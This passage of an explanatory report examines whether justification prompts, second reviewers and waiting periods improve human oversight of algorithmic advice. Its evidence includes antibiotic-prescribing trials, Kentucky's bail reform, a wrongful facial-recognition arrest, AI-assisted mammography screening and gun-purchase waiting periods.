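A justification prompt makes the reviewer write down an answer that someone else can read. The best evidence on whether this helps comes from American doctors and doesn't involve AI. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics to adults with acute respiratory infections, such as colds and bronchitis, even though viruses cause most of these infections and antibiotics don't work on viruses. Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013), in *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, suspected that more education would achieve little because many of these doctors already knew the guidelines, so they designed a prompt instead.

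### The antibiotic trials

When a doctor ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections, an alert in the electronic health record summarised the guideline against it. A doctor who still wanted to prescribe was asked to tick a box and type a reason, and was told that other clinicians would be able to see the reason in the patient's record. If the doctor prescribed without typing a reason, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". A doctor who cancelled the order didn't have to write anything. The alert did not appear for patients with conditions such as heart failure, because the guideline might not apply to them.

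The first trial found no clear effect from the prompt. Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, randomly assigned 27 doctors and a nurse practitioner at one Chicago clinic to different combinations of the prompt, a list of alternative treatments, and monthly emails comparing their prescribing with that of the best-performing colleagues. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2% in a year, but the drop was steep with or without the prompt. The odds ratio for the prompt was 0.98, where 1 means no effect. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 2.29, so the prompt could have helped a lot or made things worse. Prescribing may have improved in both groups because the clinicians all knew they were in a study and worked in the same clinic. With so little inappropriate prescribing left, any further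 effect would also have been hard to detect.

Daniella Meeker and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2016) then ran a larger trial with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. They assigned whole practices to interventions, which made clinicians in one group less likely to influence those in another. Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell in every group, but it fell about seven percentage points more with the justification prompt than in the control group. The emails comparing clinicians with their peers also reduced inappropriate prescribing relative to the control group, but the list of alternatives did not.

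The researchers then switched everything off and followed the clinicians for another year. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports the results, which Linder and colleagues published in 2017:

| Inappropriate prescribing | When the interventions ended | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Justification prompt | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |
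| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |

After the prompt was switched off, the gap between the justification and control groups shrank from 8.1 percentage points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. Only peer comparison still had a clear effect. Clinicians apparently didn't form a lasting habit from 18 months of justifying antibiotic prescriptions, so an office that wants the benefit of a prompt probably has to keep it on. The prompt did still work at the end of those 18 months, even though people often stop reading messages they see repeatedly. All the clinicians had volunteered, so reluctant staff might respond differently.

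Newer research on children's prescriptions supports feedback more than prompts. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing* (Alshehri, Alshaiban and colleagues, 2026) reviews eight randomised trials, none of which tested a typed reason. Prescribing improved in a trial that gave individual clinicians monthly feedback, and in another that combined monthly peer review with training for doctors and education for parents. Two computerised tools that gave advice made no significant difference. Alshehri, Alshaiban and colleagues conclude that accountability works more consistently than advice alone. This agrees with the adult trial, but two successful trials are weak evidence, especially as one combined several measures.

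A trial on statins, which lower cholesterol, also fits this pattern. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* (Wang and Groene, 2020) describes how researchers emailed doctors a list of eligible patients and asked them to choose whether to prescribe a statin, with a justification required. Prescribing rose by 4.1 percentage points compared with usual care, but this could have been due to chance. When doctors also saw how their prescribing compared with their peers', it rose by 5.8 points, a statistically significant increase. The two results are too close to establish that the peer comparison increased prescribing.

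### Thinking or being seen

Persell and colleagues, who designed the antibiotic prompt, expected it to work largely by showing doctors what the profession expects, exposing their choices to colleagues, and making not prescribing the default. Cancelling the order is also less work than justifying it. Supporters of justification prompts often hope for a different effect, that writing a reason will make people think.

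The trial can't separate these effects from those of any extra thinking, but the emails offer some evidence. They required no writing, yet they also reduced inappropriate prescribing, and their effect lasted longer. The researchers suggest that careful prescribing may have become part of how the doctors saw themselves. Debra Goff, an expert on antibiotic use who was not involved in the study, told CIDRAP that doctors are competitive and that "public shaming works". Public shaming seems a less likely explanation, because each doctor received their own figures by email.

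The antibiotic guideline was right for nearly all the patients who triggered the alert, so pressure to follow it improved their care whether or not doctors thought harder about their decisions. But in the invented benefits office, the model is wrong about 20 claims in every 100, and a caseworker who follows it without thinking will get all 20 wrong.

### When accountability helps

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation of having to justify yourself to others. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when it reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. It helps mainly when people know, before they commit themselves, that they will have to explain how they reached their decision to an audience they respect and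 whose views they don't know.

These conditions make it harder to satisfy the audience without thinking. A caseworker who knows the supervisor wants more suspensions can write what the supervisor wants to hear. A caseworker who has already clicked "accept" may look only for arguments that defend that choice. If the office cares only whether a decision turns out well, the caseworker has less reason to examine how they reached it. When people can't guess what the audience wants, they are more likely to look for weaknesses in their own view before someone else does. In Tetlock's experiments, people who expected to justify their views paid more attention to all the evidence and were less attached to their first impressions.

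In real offices, people usually know the views of those they answer to. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with the staff of several advertising agencies. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could lead them to favour information acceptable to the people they answered to. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion about spy agencies. After the failure to predict the 9/11 attacks and the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, critics demanded more accountability. The book warns that this is "no panacea" and recommends testing any such reform in controlled field trials.

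The antibiotic prompt met few of Tetlock's conditions. It appeared after the doctor had chosen an antibiotic, and it made clear which answer was approved. Its success is therefore better evidence that people conform when others can see their choices than that writing improves judgement. Still, doctors would have come to expect the prompt after seeing it a few times, and some may have begun to reconsider their choice before ordering.

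### Why it matters which decision needs a reason

The antibiotic alert prompted doctors for a reason only when they departed from the guideline. Green noted that some government agencies similarly require staff to justify overriding an algorithm's advice but not following it. If this requirement affects caseworkers as the prompt affected doctors, they will follow the algorithm more often. That could help an office whose staff reject too much good advice, but it would make automation bias worse.

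How strongly a prompt pushes people to agree depends partly on how much they care about getting the case right. Let *e* be the reviewer's estimate, after reading the file, of the chance that the advice is wrong. Let *b* be the number of extra minutes they would work to get the decision right, *r* the minutes it takes to justify an override, and *s* the minutes it takes to justify accepting the advice. Overriding is worthwhile for the reviewer when *eb* − *r* is greater than (1 − *e*)*b* − *s*, which simplifies to:

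*e* > ½ + (*r* − *s*) / 2*b*

If caseworkers don't have to give a reason for either accepting or overriding the tool's advice, they will override it when they think it is more likely wrong than right. Suppose a caseworker would work ten extra minutes to get a claim right, and a reason takes two minutes to write. If only overrides need a reason, the caseworker will override only when they think there is more than a 60% chance that the advice is wrong. For a tired caseworker who would work only four extra minutes, the threshold rises to 75%.

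If only acceptances need a reason, the thresholds fall to 40% and 25%, so both caseworkers will reject some advice that they think is probably right. Requiring a reason for both acceptances and rejections brings both thresholds back to 50%. The formula covers only the effort of writing, not any thinking that writing prompts or any worry about who will read the result.

### Kentucky's bail reform

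Kentucky used a similar rule for judges. After an arrest, a court officer interviewed the defendant and used a checklist to score the risk that they would miss court or be arrested again. The officer then phoned a judge, reported whether the risk was low, moderate or high, and got a bail decision within minutes. In June 2011, a new law, House Bill 463, recommended release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk. Judges could still require money, but they had to give a reason. A few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough, according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024).

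Requiring reasons for overrides would protect defendants in Kentucky, where following the recommendation helped them. But it would make it harder to protect claimants in the benefits office, where accepting a red flag stops their rent money.

The law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who made up about 90% of cases. Judges had been granting it in only 32% of all cases. Albright analysed about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, when the scoring method stayed the same. Judges had already been hearing the risk levels before the law, so it gave them a recommendation but no new information about the defendant. High-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, served as the comparison group. The recommendation increased release without money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, a relative increase of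 about 50% for those near the cut-off.

Albright thinks the recommendation protected judges from blame, because if a released defendant commits a violent crime, the judge can say that the legislature recommended release. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) similarly describes how judges use risk scores to manage their legitimacy. The duty to give a reason took effect at the same time as the recommendation, so Albright's study can't separate their effects. But judges could meet that duty in two words, so the recommendation probably mattered more.

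The median judge still departed from the recommendation about two-thirds of the time for low- and moderate-risk defendants, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). The share of these defendants who got out of jail before trial rose only from 63% to 67%, although it would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. Part of the reason may be that some of the people whom judges now released without money bail would probably have paid bail and gone home anyway.

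The effect also faded. Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studied the reform, told The Intercept (2020) that judges "were going back to their prior ways". By the start of 2016, more than half of the initial increase in release without money bail had disappeared. Judges gave their reasons by phone to a court employee, while doctors put theirs in a record that colleagues could read. That difference may help explain why the antibiotic prompt's effect held up better, though the settings differ in many other ways. These findings don't show whether the judges were right to depart from the recommendation so often.

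### Racial gaps in Kentucky

The reform also helped white defendants more than Black defendants. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* reports that moderate-risk Black defendants became less likely to get pretrial release than white defendants at the same risk level, a gap not observable before the law. Albright found a similar pattern among defendants with identical scores, which arose mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation. Albright suggests these judges may have felt that the recommendation gave them less political cover.

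A gap like this can appear even if every judge treats Black and white defendants the same. Suppose one judge sees 90 white and 10 Black defendants and follows the recommendation for 60% of each group. Another sees 50 of each and follows it for 30% of each group. Across both courts, 49% of white defendants benefit from the recommendation, compared with 35% of Black defendants.

Someone who read the judges' reasons one at a time would probably miss the problem, since "flight risk" could sound plausible in every case. To find it, they would have to compare how often each judge departs from the recommendation, and for whom. A benefits office that collects written reasons would need to make the same comparison across caseworkers and local branches.

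### Three ways to ask for reasons

An office can ask caseworkers for reasons when they override the model, when they accept its advice, or both. The hypothetical caseworker from the earlier table, working without friction, accepts the advice on 88 of 100 claims and overrides it on 12. The last column below assumes that each reason takes two minutes to write and that the caseworker's decisions stay the same.

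| Reason required for | Overreliance | Wrongful override | Writing time per 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding only | Likely to rise | Likely to fall | 24 minutes |
| Accepting only | Likely to fall | Likely to rise | 176 minutes |
| Both | Falls if writing leads to better checking | Falls if writing leads to better checking | 200 minutes |

The antibiotic trials and the Kentucky reform both tested requiring people to give reasons for departing from advice. The results support the prediction that this requirement makes people follow the advice more often, although in Kentucky the recommendation itself may explain most of the change. There is much less evidence for the predictions about the other two designs. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment with the cartoon dog, having to type a response showed no clear benefit.

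Asking caseworkers for reasons only when they override the model takes the least time, so an office may choose this design even if its main worry is overreliance. Asking only when they accept the model's output seems to address that worry better. But if the model is usually right, caseworkers will mostly be defending good decisions and may start to reuse the same sentence. Asking in both cases treats the two choices most evenly, but writing the reasons takes two-thirds as long as the caseworker originally spent on all 100 claims.

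A less time-consuming alternative is to ask for a reason whenever a caseworker suspends a payment, whatever the model recommends. Caseworkers would have to explain why they accepted a red flag, but could dismiss one or follow advice to pay without writing anything. Like the antibiotic prompt, this would discourage one action, and it would have the same trade-off as any friction applied only to adverse decisions.

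The office could also choose more carefully who reads the reasons. Lerner and Tetlock's work suggests telling caseworkers at the start of the day that an appeals officer they don't know will read some of their reasons and ask how they reached the decision. The officer should care whether the caseworker weighed the evidence, not how often they agreed with the model. Caseworkers might take this more seriously than a text box nobody appears to read, and the office could ask about only a few claims a day.

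### Reasons written by AI

A caseworker could now paste a claim into a chatbot and get a fluent reason for either decision in seconds. The antibiotic trials began before doctors had such tools, so a doctor who saw the alert had to write something, leave a blank that colleagues could see, or cancel the order. With a chatbot, *r* and *s* in the formula above would both fall almost to zero, and the prompt would no longer make either choice much harder. The caseworker would also lose any benefit of working out the reason themselves.

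When AI generates the written reasons, accountability might suffer less than the caseworker's thinking, because the caseworker's name is still on the decision and a colleague could still ask about it. But the colleague would learn less from the text. If a caseworker types "looks suspicious" on forty claims, a supervisor can see that something is wrong. Forty generated reasons could all include the right dates and income figures even if the caseworker had read none of the files. A claimant appealing a mistaken suspension could also find a well-written reason harder to challenge than a careless one.

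AI drafting could also push staff back towards agreeing with the tool. Suppose the office requires reasons for both accepting and overriding a red flag, and the decision aid offers to draft them. It can draft reasons for accepting the flag from the data that produced it. But a caseworker who disagrees because of a letter that was never entered into the model still has to explain the letter. Accepting then takes no writing and overriding takes two minutes, as if the office required reasons only for overrides.

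The office could switch off AI drafting of the written reasons, although it can't easily stop caseworkers from using another tool. It could also ask caseworkers to identify the document that most strongly contradicts their decision, so that they have to open the file, but an AI with access to the file could find that document too. A short conversation would be harder to delegate. The day after a decision, a supervisor could pick a few claims at random and ask the caseworker to explain them without the written reason on the screen.

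It is not known how much a justification prompt is weakened when AI drafts the reasons. A test on old claims could compare three groups of caseworkers: those who write their own reasons, those who use AI drafts and those who give no reasons. If the group using drafts accepted as many wrong flags as the group giving no reasons, and those who wrote their own accepted fewer, the benefit would have come from caseworkers writing the reasons themselves.

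## Does a second person catch what the first one missed?

A two-person rule involves a colleague before anyone acts on a decision, whereas a colleague might read a caseworker's written reasons weeks later, or never. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act sets such a rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people without their active involvement, usually by their faces. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The European Commission's examples include software that compares a CCTV image with a database of pictures taken from the internet.

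The exception could be large. In policing, migration, border control and asylum, the requirement does not apply where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A member state could therefore exempt its police, whose mistakes with face searches can put someone in jail.

### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In July 2025, officers arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, at her home in Tennessee for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, more than 1,000 miles away. She says she had never been there. Sottile reports in CNN's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that police in neighbouring West Fargo had searched for the face on a fake ID using Clearview AI, which holds billions of photos scraped from the internet. They sent the result to Fargo detectives, who wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also submitted surveillance photos of the suspect. According to Reason's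 *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026), a Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps's licence and social media photos and did not catch the mistake.

Lipps spent more than five months in jail, although some of that time may have been for an alleged probation violation in Tennessee. She got out on Christmas Eve, after her defence produced bank records showing she was in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. She is suing for $10 million, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). Fargo's police chief admitted errors in the investigation, but the city denies her allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026).

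At least four parties handled the case before the arrest: an investigator in West Fargo, a detective in Fargo, the prosecutor's office and the judge who signed the warrant. Everyone after the investigator started from the same match. Even two officers comparing the photographs separately might have agreed on the wrong woman, because face-search software picks out the most similar faces it can find, so a wrong match tends to look right. Checking where Lipps had been that spring would have provided evidence that did not depend on her face. Her lawyers say they have seen no sign that the police checked.

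Fargo's police now send every facial recognition match to a commander once a month. The commander could spot a pattern of bad matches, but may not see them until weeks after an arrest. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists similar cases across the United States.

### How much a second reviewer can add

If two reviewers each miss an error with probability *m*, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss it with probability *m*². For example, two people who each miss 20% of errors would together miss only 4%.

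In practice, their misses are usually related. Let *r* be the correlation between them, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the two reviewers always miss the same errors. Then:

probability that both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

The second reviewer catches a share (1 − *m*)(1 − *r*) of the errors that the first one missed. With *m* at 20%, the results are:

| Correlation (*r*) | Errors both reviewers miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
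|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer does just as much work but catches only half as many of the first reviewer's misses as an independent reviewer would.

Two reviewers will inevitably make some of the same mistakes because some errors are hard for anyone to spot. Showing both the same AI output adds more shared mistakes, even if it makes neither reviewer worse on their own. Suppose the model has wrongly flagged 100 honest claimants. Without seeing the flags, each of two caseworkers would wrongly suspend 20 of them, and if their mistakes were unrelated, both would suspend the same person in only about four cases. If both see the flags, suppose the flag convinces both of them on ten claims, and each makes ten unrelated mistakes on the other 90.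 Each still wrongly suspends 20 people, but they now agree on about 11, so almost three times as many honest claimants lose their money despite two checks.

Engineers call this problem common-cause failure. In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the debris cut all three hydraulic systems, which were supposed to back one another up.

There is some evidence that a wrong AI suggestion can mislead reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong. These studies were small or not randomised, and they tested doctors one at a time. But if the same bad suggestion misleads most doctors in the same way, a second doctor who sees it is unlikely to catch the first one's mistake.

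### When each person relies on the other

A second reviewer can also change how hard the first one works. Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a task because they share it. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested for this in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016) with 36 people, nearly all students, who did three tasks modelled on a chemical plant's control room. In one task, an automated system diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber, and participants could click to check the readings behind the diagnosis. Some worked alone. Others believed that a partner at the next desk was checking the same diagnoses and that only the pair's joint result would count.

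Out of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked 112 on average, and people with a partner checked 85 each. Together, the two partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If both had worked independently and as hard as the people working alone, they would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore eliminated roughly half of the coverage the second person could have added. The experiment was too small to rule out a real advantage for pairs, and because the automation never failed, the experiment measured effort rather than errors caught.

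Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) filled that gap with two experiments in which the automation sometimes failed. People with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair did no better than one person. But when people with a partner expected feedback on their own performance, they each did about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person. This fits the research on accountability.

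If each reviewer catches 25% fewer errors when paired, that is enough to cancel most of the benefit of a second reviewer. For example, if a caseworker would catch 80% of errors alone but only 60% when paired, two caseworkers whose misses are independent catch 84% between them. If a caseworker would catch 95% alone, the same 25% drop means the pair catches only about 92%, which is less than one caseworker would catch alone.

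The political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar argument in 2004, that adding guards at nuclear sites might make security worse. As Cymek and colleagues explain, he calculated that if loafing made people about 15% less reliable, teams of two or three would still do better than one person, but larger teams would eventually do worse. The argument therefore applies more to long chains of approval, like the one in Fargo, than to a second reviewer. Managers can add to the problem if they treat the second check as a reason to give the first caseworker less time.

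### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain high-risk medicines before a patient receives them, but the benefit is uncertain. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking, compared with 2.98 with single-checking. That is about one fewer error for every 1,160 medicines, and the researchers doubted that the difference mattered clinically. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that a later systematic review did not find enough evidence that double-checking reduces errors.

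Most of the studies in that review did not establish whether nurses had checked independently, or even define what that meant, so their data would look the same whether the rule didn't work or nobody followed it. *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for hospital staff, suggests that failure to follow the rule is common. Participants completed a median of one of the seven steps in the double-check. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% did any of the other steps.

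*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (2026), a systematic review, lists reasons nurses don't always double-check, including interruptions, heavy workloads, having no second nurse nearby and not seeing the need. It also distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones, in which the second nurse already knows what answer to expect. A nurse who holds up a syringe and asks a colleague "five millilitres, yes?" has primed the check, but the form will have the same two signatures as it would for an independent one.

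The same could easily happen in the benefits office. If a supervisor's screen reads "high risk – caseworker recommends suspension", with a button marked "confirm", the supervisor sees two judgments in favor of suspension before opening the file.

These findings are more useful as a warning about how people carry out second checks than as an estimate of how many errors a second check would catch in casework. A nurse mostly checks that a label, a prescription and a wristband agree, while a caseworker often has to decide what the facts mean, so two caseworkers can honestly disagree.

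### Double reading of mammograms

Breast cancer screening offers much better evidence. European guidelines recommend that two readers look at every screening mammogram. If they disagree, many programmes send the case to arbitration by other readers or a group. Double reading found only about 70% of cancers in Germany's programme, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Some of the rest were probably invisible to any reader.

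The largest randomised trial of AI in screening is Sweden's MASAI trial, with almost 106,000 women. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, AI first estimated the risk on each scan. One radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate risk and two read those with high risk, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings, and 5.0 per 1,000 in the standard group.

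Finding more cancers may not help women if the extra ones are harmless and dangerous ones are still missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds because the last scan missed them or they were not yet visible. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI support was not meaningfully worse. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how often screening found cancers that would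 never have caused harm.

For most scans, then, one radiologist with AI did at least as well as two radiologists without it. MASAI had no group with a single radiologist and no AI, so we can't tell how much the second radiologist added. The result still complicates the case for hiding AI output from reviewers. The radiologists in MASAI saw the AI's marks and the group still did better, perhaps because a mark on an image is easy to check and the AI was very good. Showing reviewers a tool's output can lead them to share more mistakes and still be worthwhile if it prevents more mistakes than it causes.

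Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing AI as a straight replacement for a radiologist, because its radiologists could not see the AI's assessment. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found about 2% fewer. Both differences could be due to chance, but the results ruled out a large loss in either case.

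The benefit of a second opinion also depends on whether the person who settles disagreements can tell when it is right. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) reran the screening of 50,000 women in Britain's National Health Service with AI in place of the second reader. Twenty-two human readers arbitrated 8,732 cases. The AI arrangement was no worse than two human readers, within a margin of five percentage points. The arbitrators correctly dismissed many of the AI's false alarms, but they also dismissed some scans on which the AI had been right to suspect cancer, including cancers that doctors found only later.

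Screening programmes have advantages that a benefits office lacks. Both readers look at the same image, which contains most of the relevant evidence. A biopsy or a later diagnosis also usually shows which reader was right, whereas a caseworker may never learn that a claimant was honest.

### What the second reviewer should see

A second caseworker is most useful when they don't know what the first one decided. Hiding the decision from the screen may not be enough. If the office sends only proposed suspensions for a second check, anyone who receives a claim knows a colleague wanted to suspend it. The office would have to mix in some claims that the first caseworker wanted to pay. This takes extra staff time, but it lets the office find out how often caseworkers pay claims they should have questioned.

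The second caseworker should also read the file before seeing the model's flag, or without seeing it at all. The first caseworker can still use the flag, so the office still benefits from the model's advice while someone else forms a view that doesn't depend on it. This works only if the file contains better evidence than the flag. If the income record is wrong, two caseworkers who read it will probably make the same mistake, and a phone call to the claimant would help more than a second reading.

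Article 14(5) is difficult to reconcile with this condition. It requires two people to verify a match separately, so that neither is swayed by the other, but they can hardly verify a match without knowing that the software made one. An organisation could avoid this problem by showing each reviewer the original image with several similar faces, including the match, and asking which of them, if any, is the same person. A reviewer who picked a different face, or none, would give the organisation reason to doubt the match. Even this would not have fully protected Lipps, because her face might have been the closest of the group.

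The second reviewer also has to be free to disagree. A junior caseworker who reviews a manager's decisions will soon find reasons to agree, and so will anyone who has to argue and stay late after objecting. It helps to decide in advance what happens after a disagreement. In the benefits office, for example, the claimant could keep the rent money until a third person had looked at the case.

That default also blocks more correct decisions, because both people must agree before the office acts. If each caseworker wrongly rejects 5% of correct flags, and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair will reject nearly 10% of correct flags. Many people would accept that when a suspension could make an honest family lose its home. Cancer screening usually works the other way round. One worried reader can be enough to trigger a further look, because the greater fear is missing a cancer.

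Cymek's results suggest that each caseworker should get feedback on their own performance. The office could add a few old claims with known outcomes to the queue and show caseworkers how they did on them. Without some way to see who missed what, two people can share a decision without either feeling responsible for it.

### Whether the second reviewer could be an AI

EU law doesn't allow an AI to be the second checker for biometric matches, because Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires two natural persons. In other settings, an AI checker is quick, and its checks don't become less thorough because someone else is also checking. The human's still might, because a caseworker who knows that an AI will review every decision has the same excuse to relax as one with a human partner.

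The mammography studies suggest that an AI can serve as the second reader when its mistakes differ from people's. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) found that humans and AI detected many, but not all, of the same cancers. It estimated that replacing one of two human readers with AI would raise detection by 18% to 20%. The human-AI pair also missed 40 cancers that two human readers had caught, and 35 of those were high-risk.

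In these studies, though, the AI was checking a radiologist. The benefits office would be adding a second model to check its first. If the second model learned from the same past decisions, it would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes, such as flagging seasonal workers, even if it came from a different supplier. A language model that read claimants' letters would have a better chance of finding something new, because the first model doesn't use them. It could review a claim after the caseworker had decided and send any disagreement to someone else.

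Accuracy alone is a poor guide to which AI to choose. Suppose a caseworker misses 20 of 100 errors in a set of old claims. Model A misses only 10, but the caseworker also missed eight of those, so it catches 12 of the caseworker's 20. Model B misses 25, but the caseworker missed only four of those, so it catches 16. If both models raise equally few false alarms, the office should choose Model B, although it misses more than twice as many errors on its own.

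## Does waiting help?

A delay takes less staff time than a second review because nobody has to read a file twice. The benefits office could add one at three points. It could hide the red flag for half a minute after the caseworker opens a claim. It could disable the "accept" button until the claim has been open for a minimum time. Or it could let the caseworker decide at once but wait two weeks before stopping the payment.

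| Delay | What it could achieve |
|---|---|
| Before the flag appears | The caseworker forms a first impression from the file |
| Before the caseworker can decide | Nobody can approve a suspension with one quick click |
| Before the decision takes effect | Strong feelings fade, new facts arrive and the claimant can object |

The two-week wait is the classic cooling-off period. Most of the evidence on it comes from gun sales, consumer contracts and bargaining games.

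### Gun purchases

Some US states make people who buy a handgun wait before collecting it, typically for two to seven days. The wait is meant to give someone who wants a gun out of anger or despair time to feel differently. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compared changes in gun deaths from 1970 to 2014 between states that adopted waiting periods and other states. It estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%, or 36 a year in an average state, and gun suicides by 7% to 11%. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, so people had probably not just switched weapons.

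States choose when to pass gun laws, and something else may change at the same time. The researchers therefore looked separately at 19 states that had to introduce a wait between 1994 and 1998 because of a federal law, the Brady Act. The estimate for gun homicides was again 17%. But the Act's five-day wait was meant to give police time for a background check. The researchers adjusted for background checks, but they may not have fully separated the effect of cooling off from that of learning more about the buyer.

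RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) rated the evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides as "moderate". A later analysis by RAND researchers, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024), covered four decades of deaths and accounted for several kinds of gun law at once. It estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by 1%, with a 95% interval from a 13% reduction to a 14% increase. This casts doubt on the earlier estimate of a 17% reduction, which lies outside that range. However, the method assumed that no single law was likely to change deaths by more than about 20%, which pulls large estimates towards zero, so the two results may be closer than they look.

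Estimates for suicide vary too. Schell and colleagues found a 2% reduction in gun suicides, which could easily be due to chance. Arnold and Priestley found a reduction of about 5%, according to ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period, as one would expect if the delay itself mattered.

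In *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026) estimated that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by 12%, and by more when the wait is longer. But when states repealed their waiting periods, suicides by other methods rose by 12.6% and gun suicides by only 4.5%. A gun law should not affect other suicides more than gun suicides, so other changes in those states probably explain part of the result. Overall, waiting periods probably prevent some gun suicides, but their effect on homicides is uncertain.

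### Cancelling a contract

US consumer law gives people three days to cancel some contracts, such as those they sign at home with a salesperson present. The law professor Jeff Sovern told Marketplace (2024) that few people seem to use the right. In 2010, Sovern's research assistants phoned 1,875 businesses, and 200 answered their questions. Of the 155 that gave customers written notice of the right to cancel, 35% said no customer ever canceled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did.

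These businesses were describing their own customers, and only about one in ten of the businesses contacted took part. Low use also doesn't prove that the right is worthless, because most buyers may be happy with what they bought. Sovern adds that sellers may offer better deals because they know customers can back out. Similarly, a caseworker might take more care over a suspension that a claimant could easily challenge.

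In *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, Harrison reports more discouraging results from research at Deakin University in Australia. Buyers with a cooling-off period did not change their minds even when they thought the alternative was better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in.

An office that adds a cooling-off period has to decide what happens if nobody acts. If a suspension goes ahead unless the caseworker cancels it, most caseworkers will probably never look at it again. The office could instead drop the suspension unless the caseworker confirms it the next day. The caseworker would then at least have to respond a second time, although someone who approved forty flags without much thought could confirm them the same way.

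### Bargaining

Bargaining experiments show more clearly how a short wait affects feelings. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If they reject it, neither player gets anything. People often reject small offers even though it costs them money, apparently because the offers make them angry.

In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) had 168 students play the game in pairs, with €10 to split. In one group, the second player could respond immediately. In the other, the second player saw the offer, then spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire before responding.

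| Offer | Accepted without delay | Accepted after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| €1 | 0% | 66% |
| €2 | 16% | 75% |

The delay made no significant difference to larger offers. There were only 42 pairs in each group, so the percentages for small offers come from few people. The questionnaires covered trivial preferences, puzzles or social justice, and the researchers found no sign that the topic mattered. The players were busy with something else for most of the ten minutes, so the delay may have worked because their anger faded rather than because they thought harder about the offer.

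A longer wait does not always have this effect. *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* describes a large internet experiment in which some players had 24 hours before responding. The paper reports fewer rejections after the wait when players bargained over lottery tickets for large prizes, but not when they bargained over cash.

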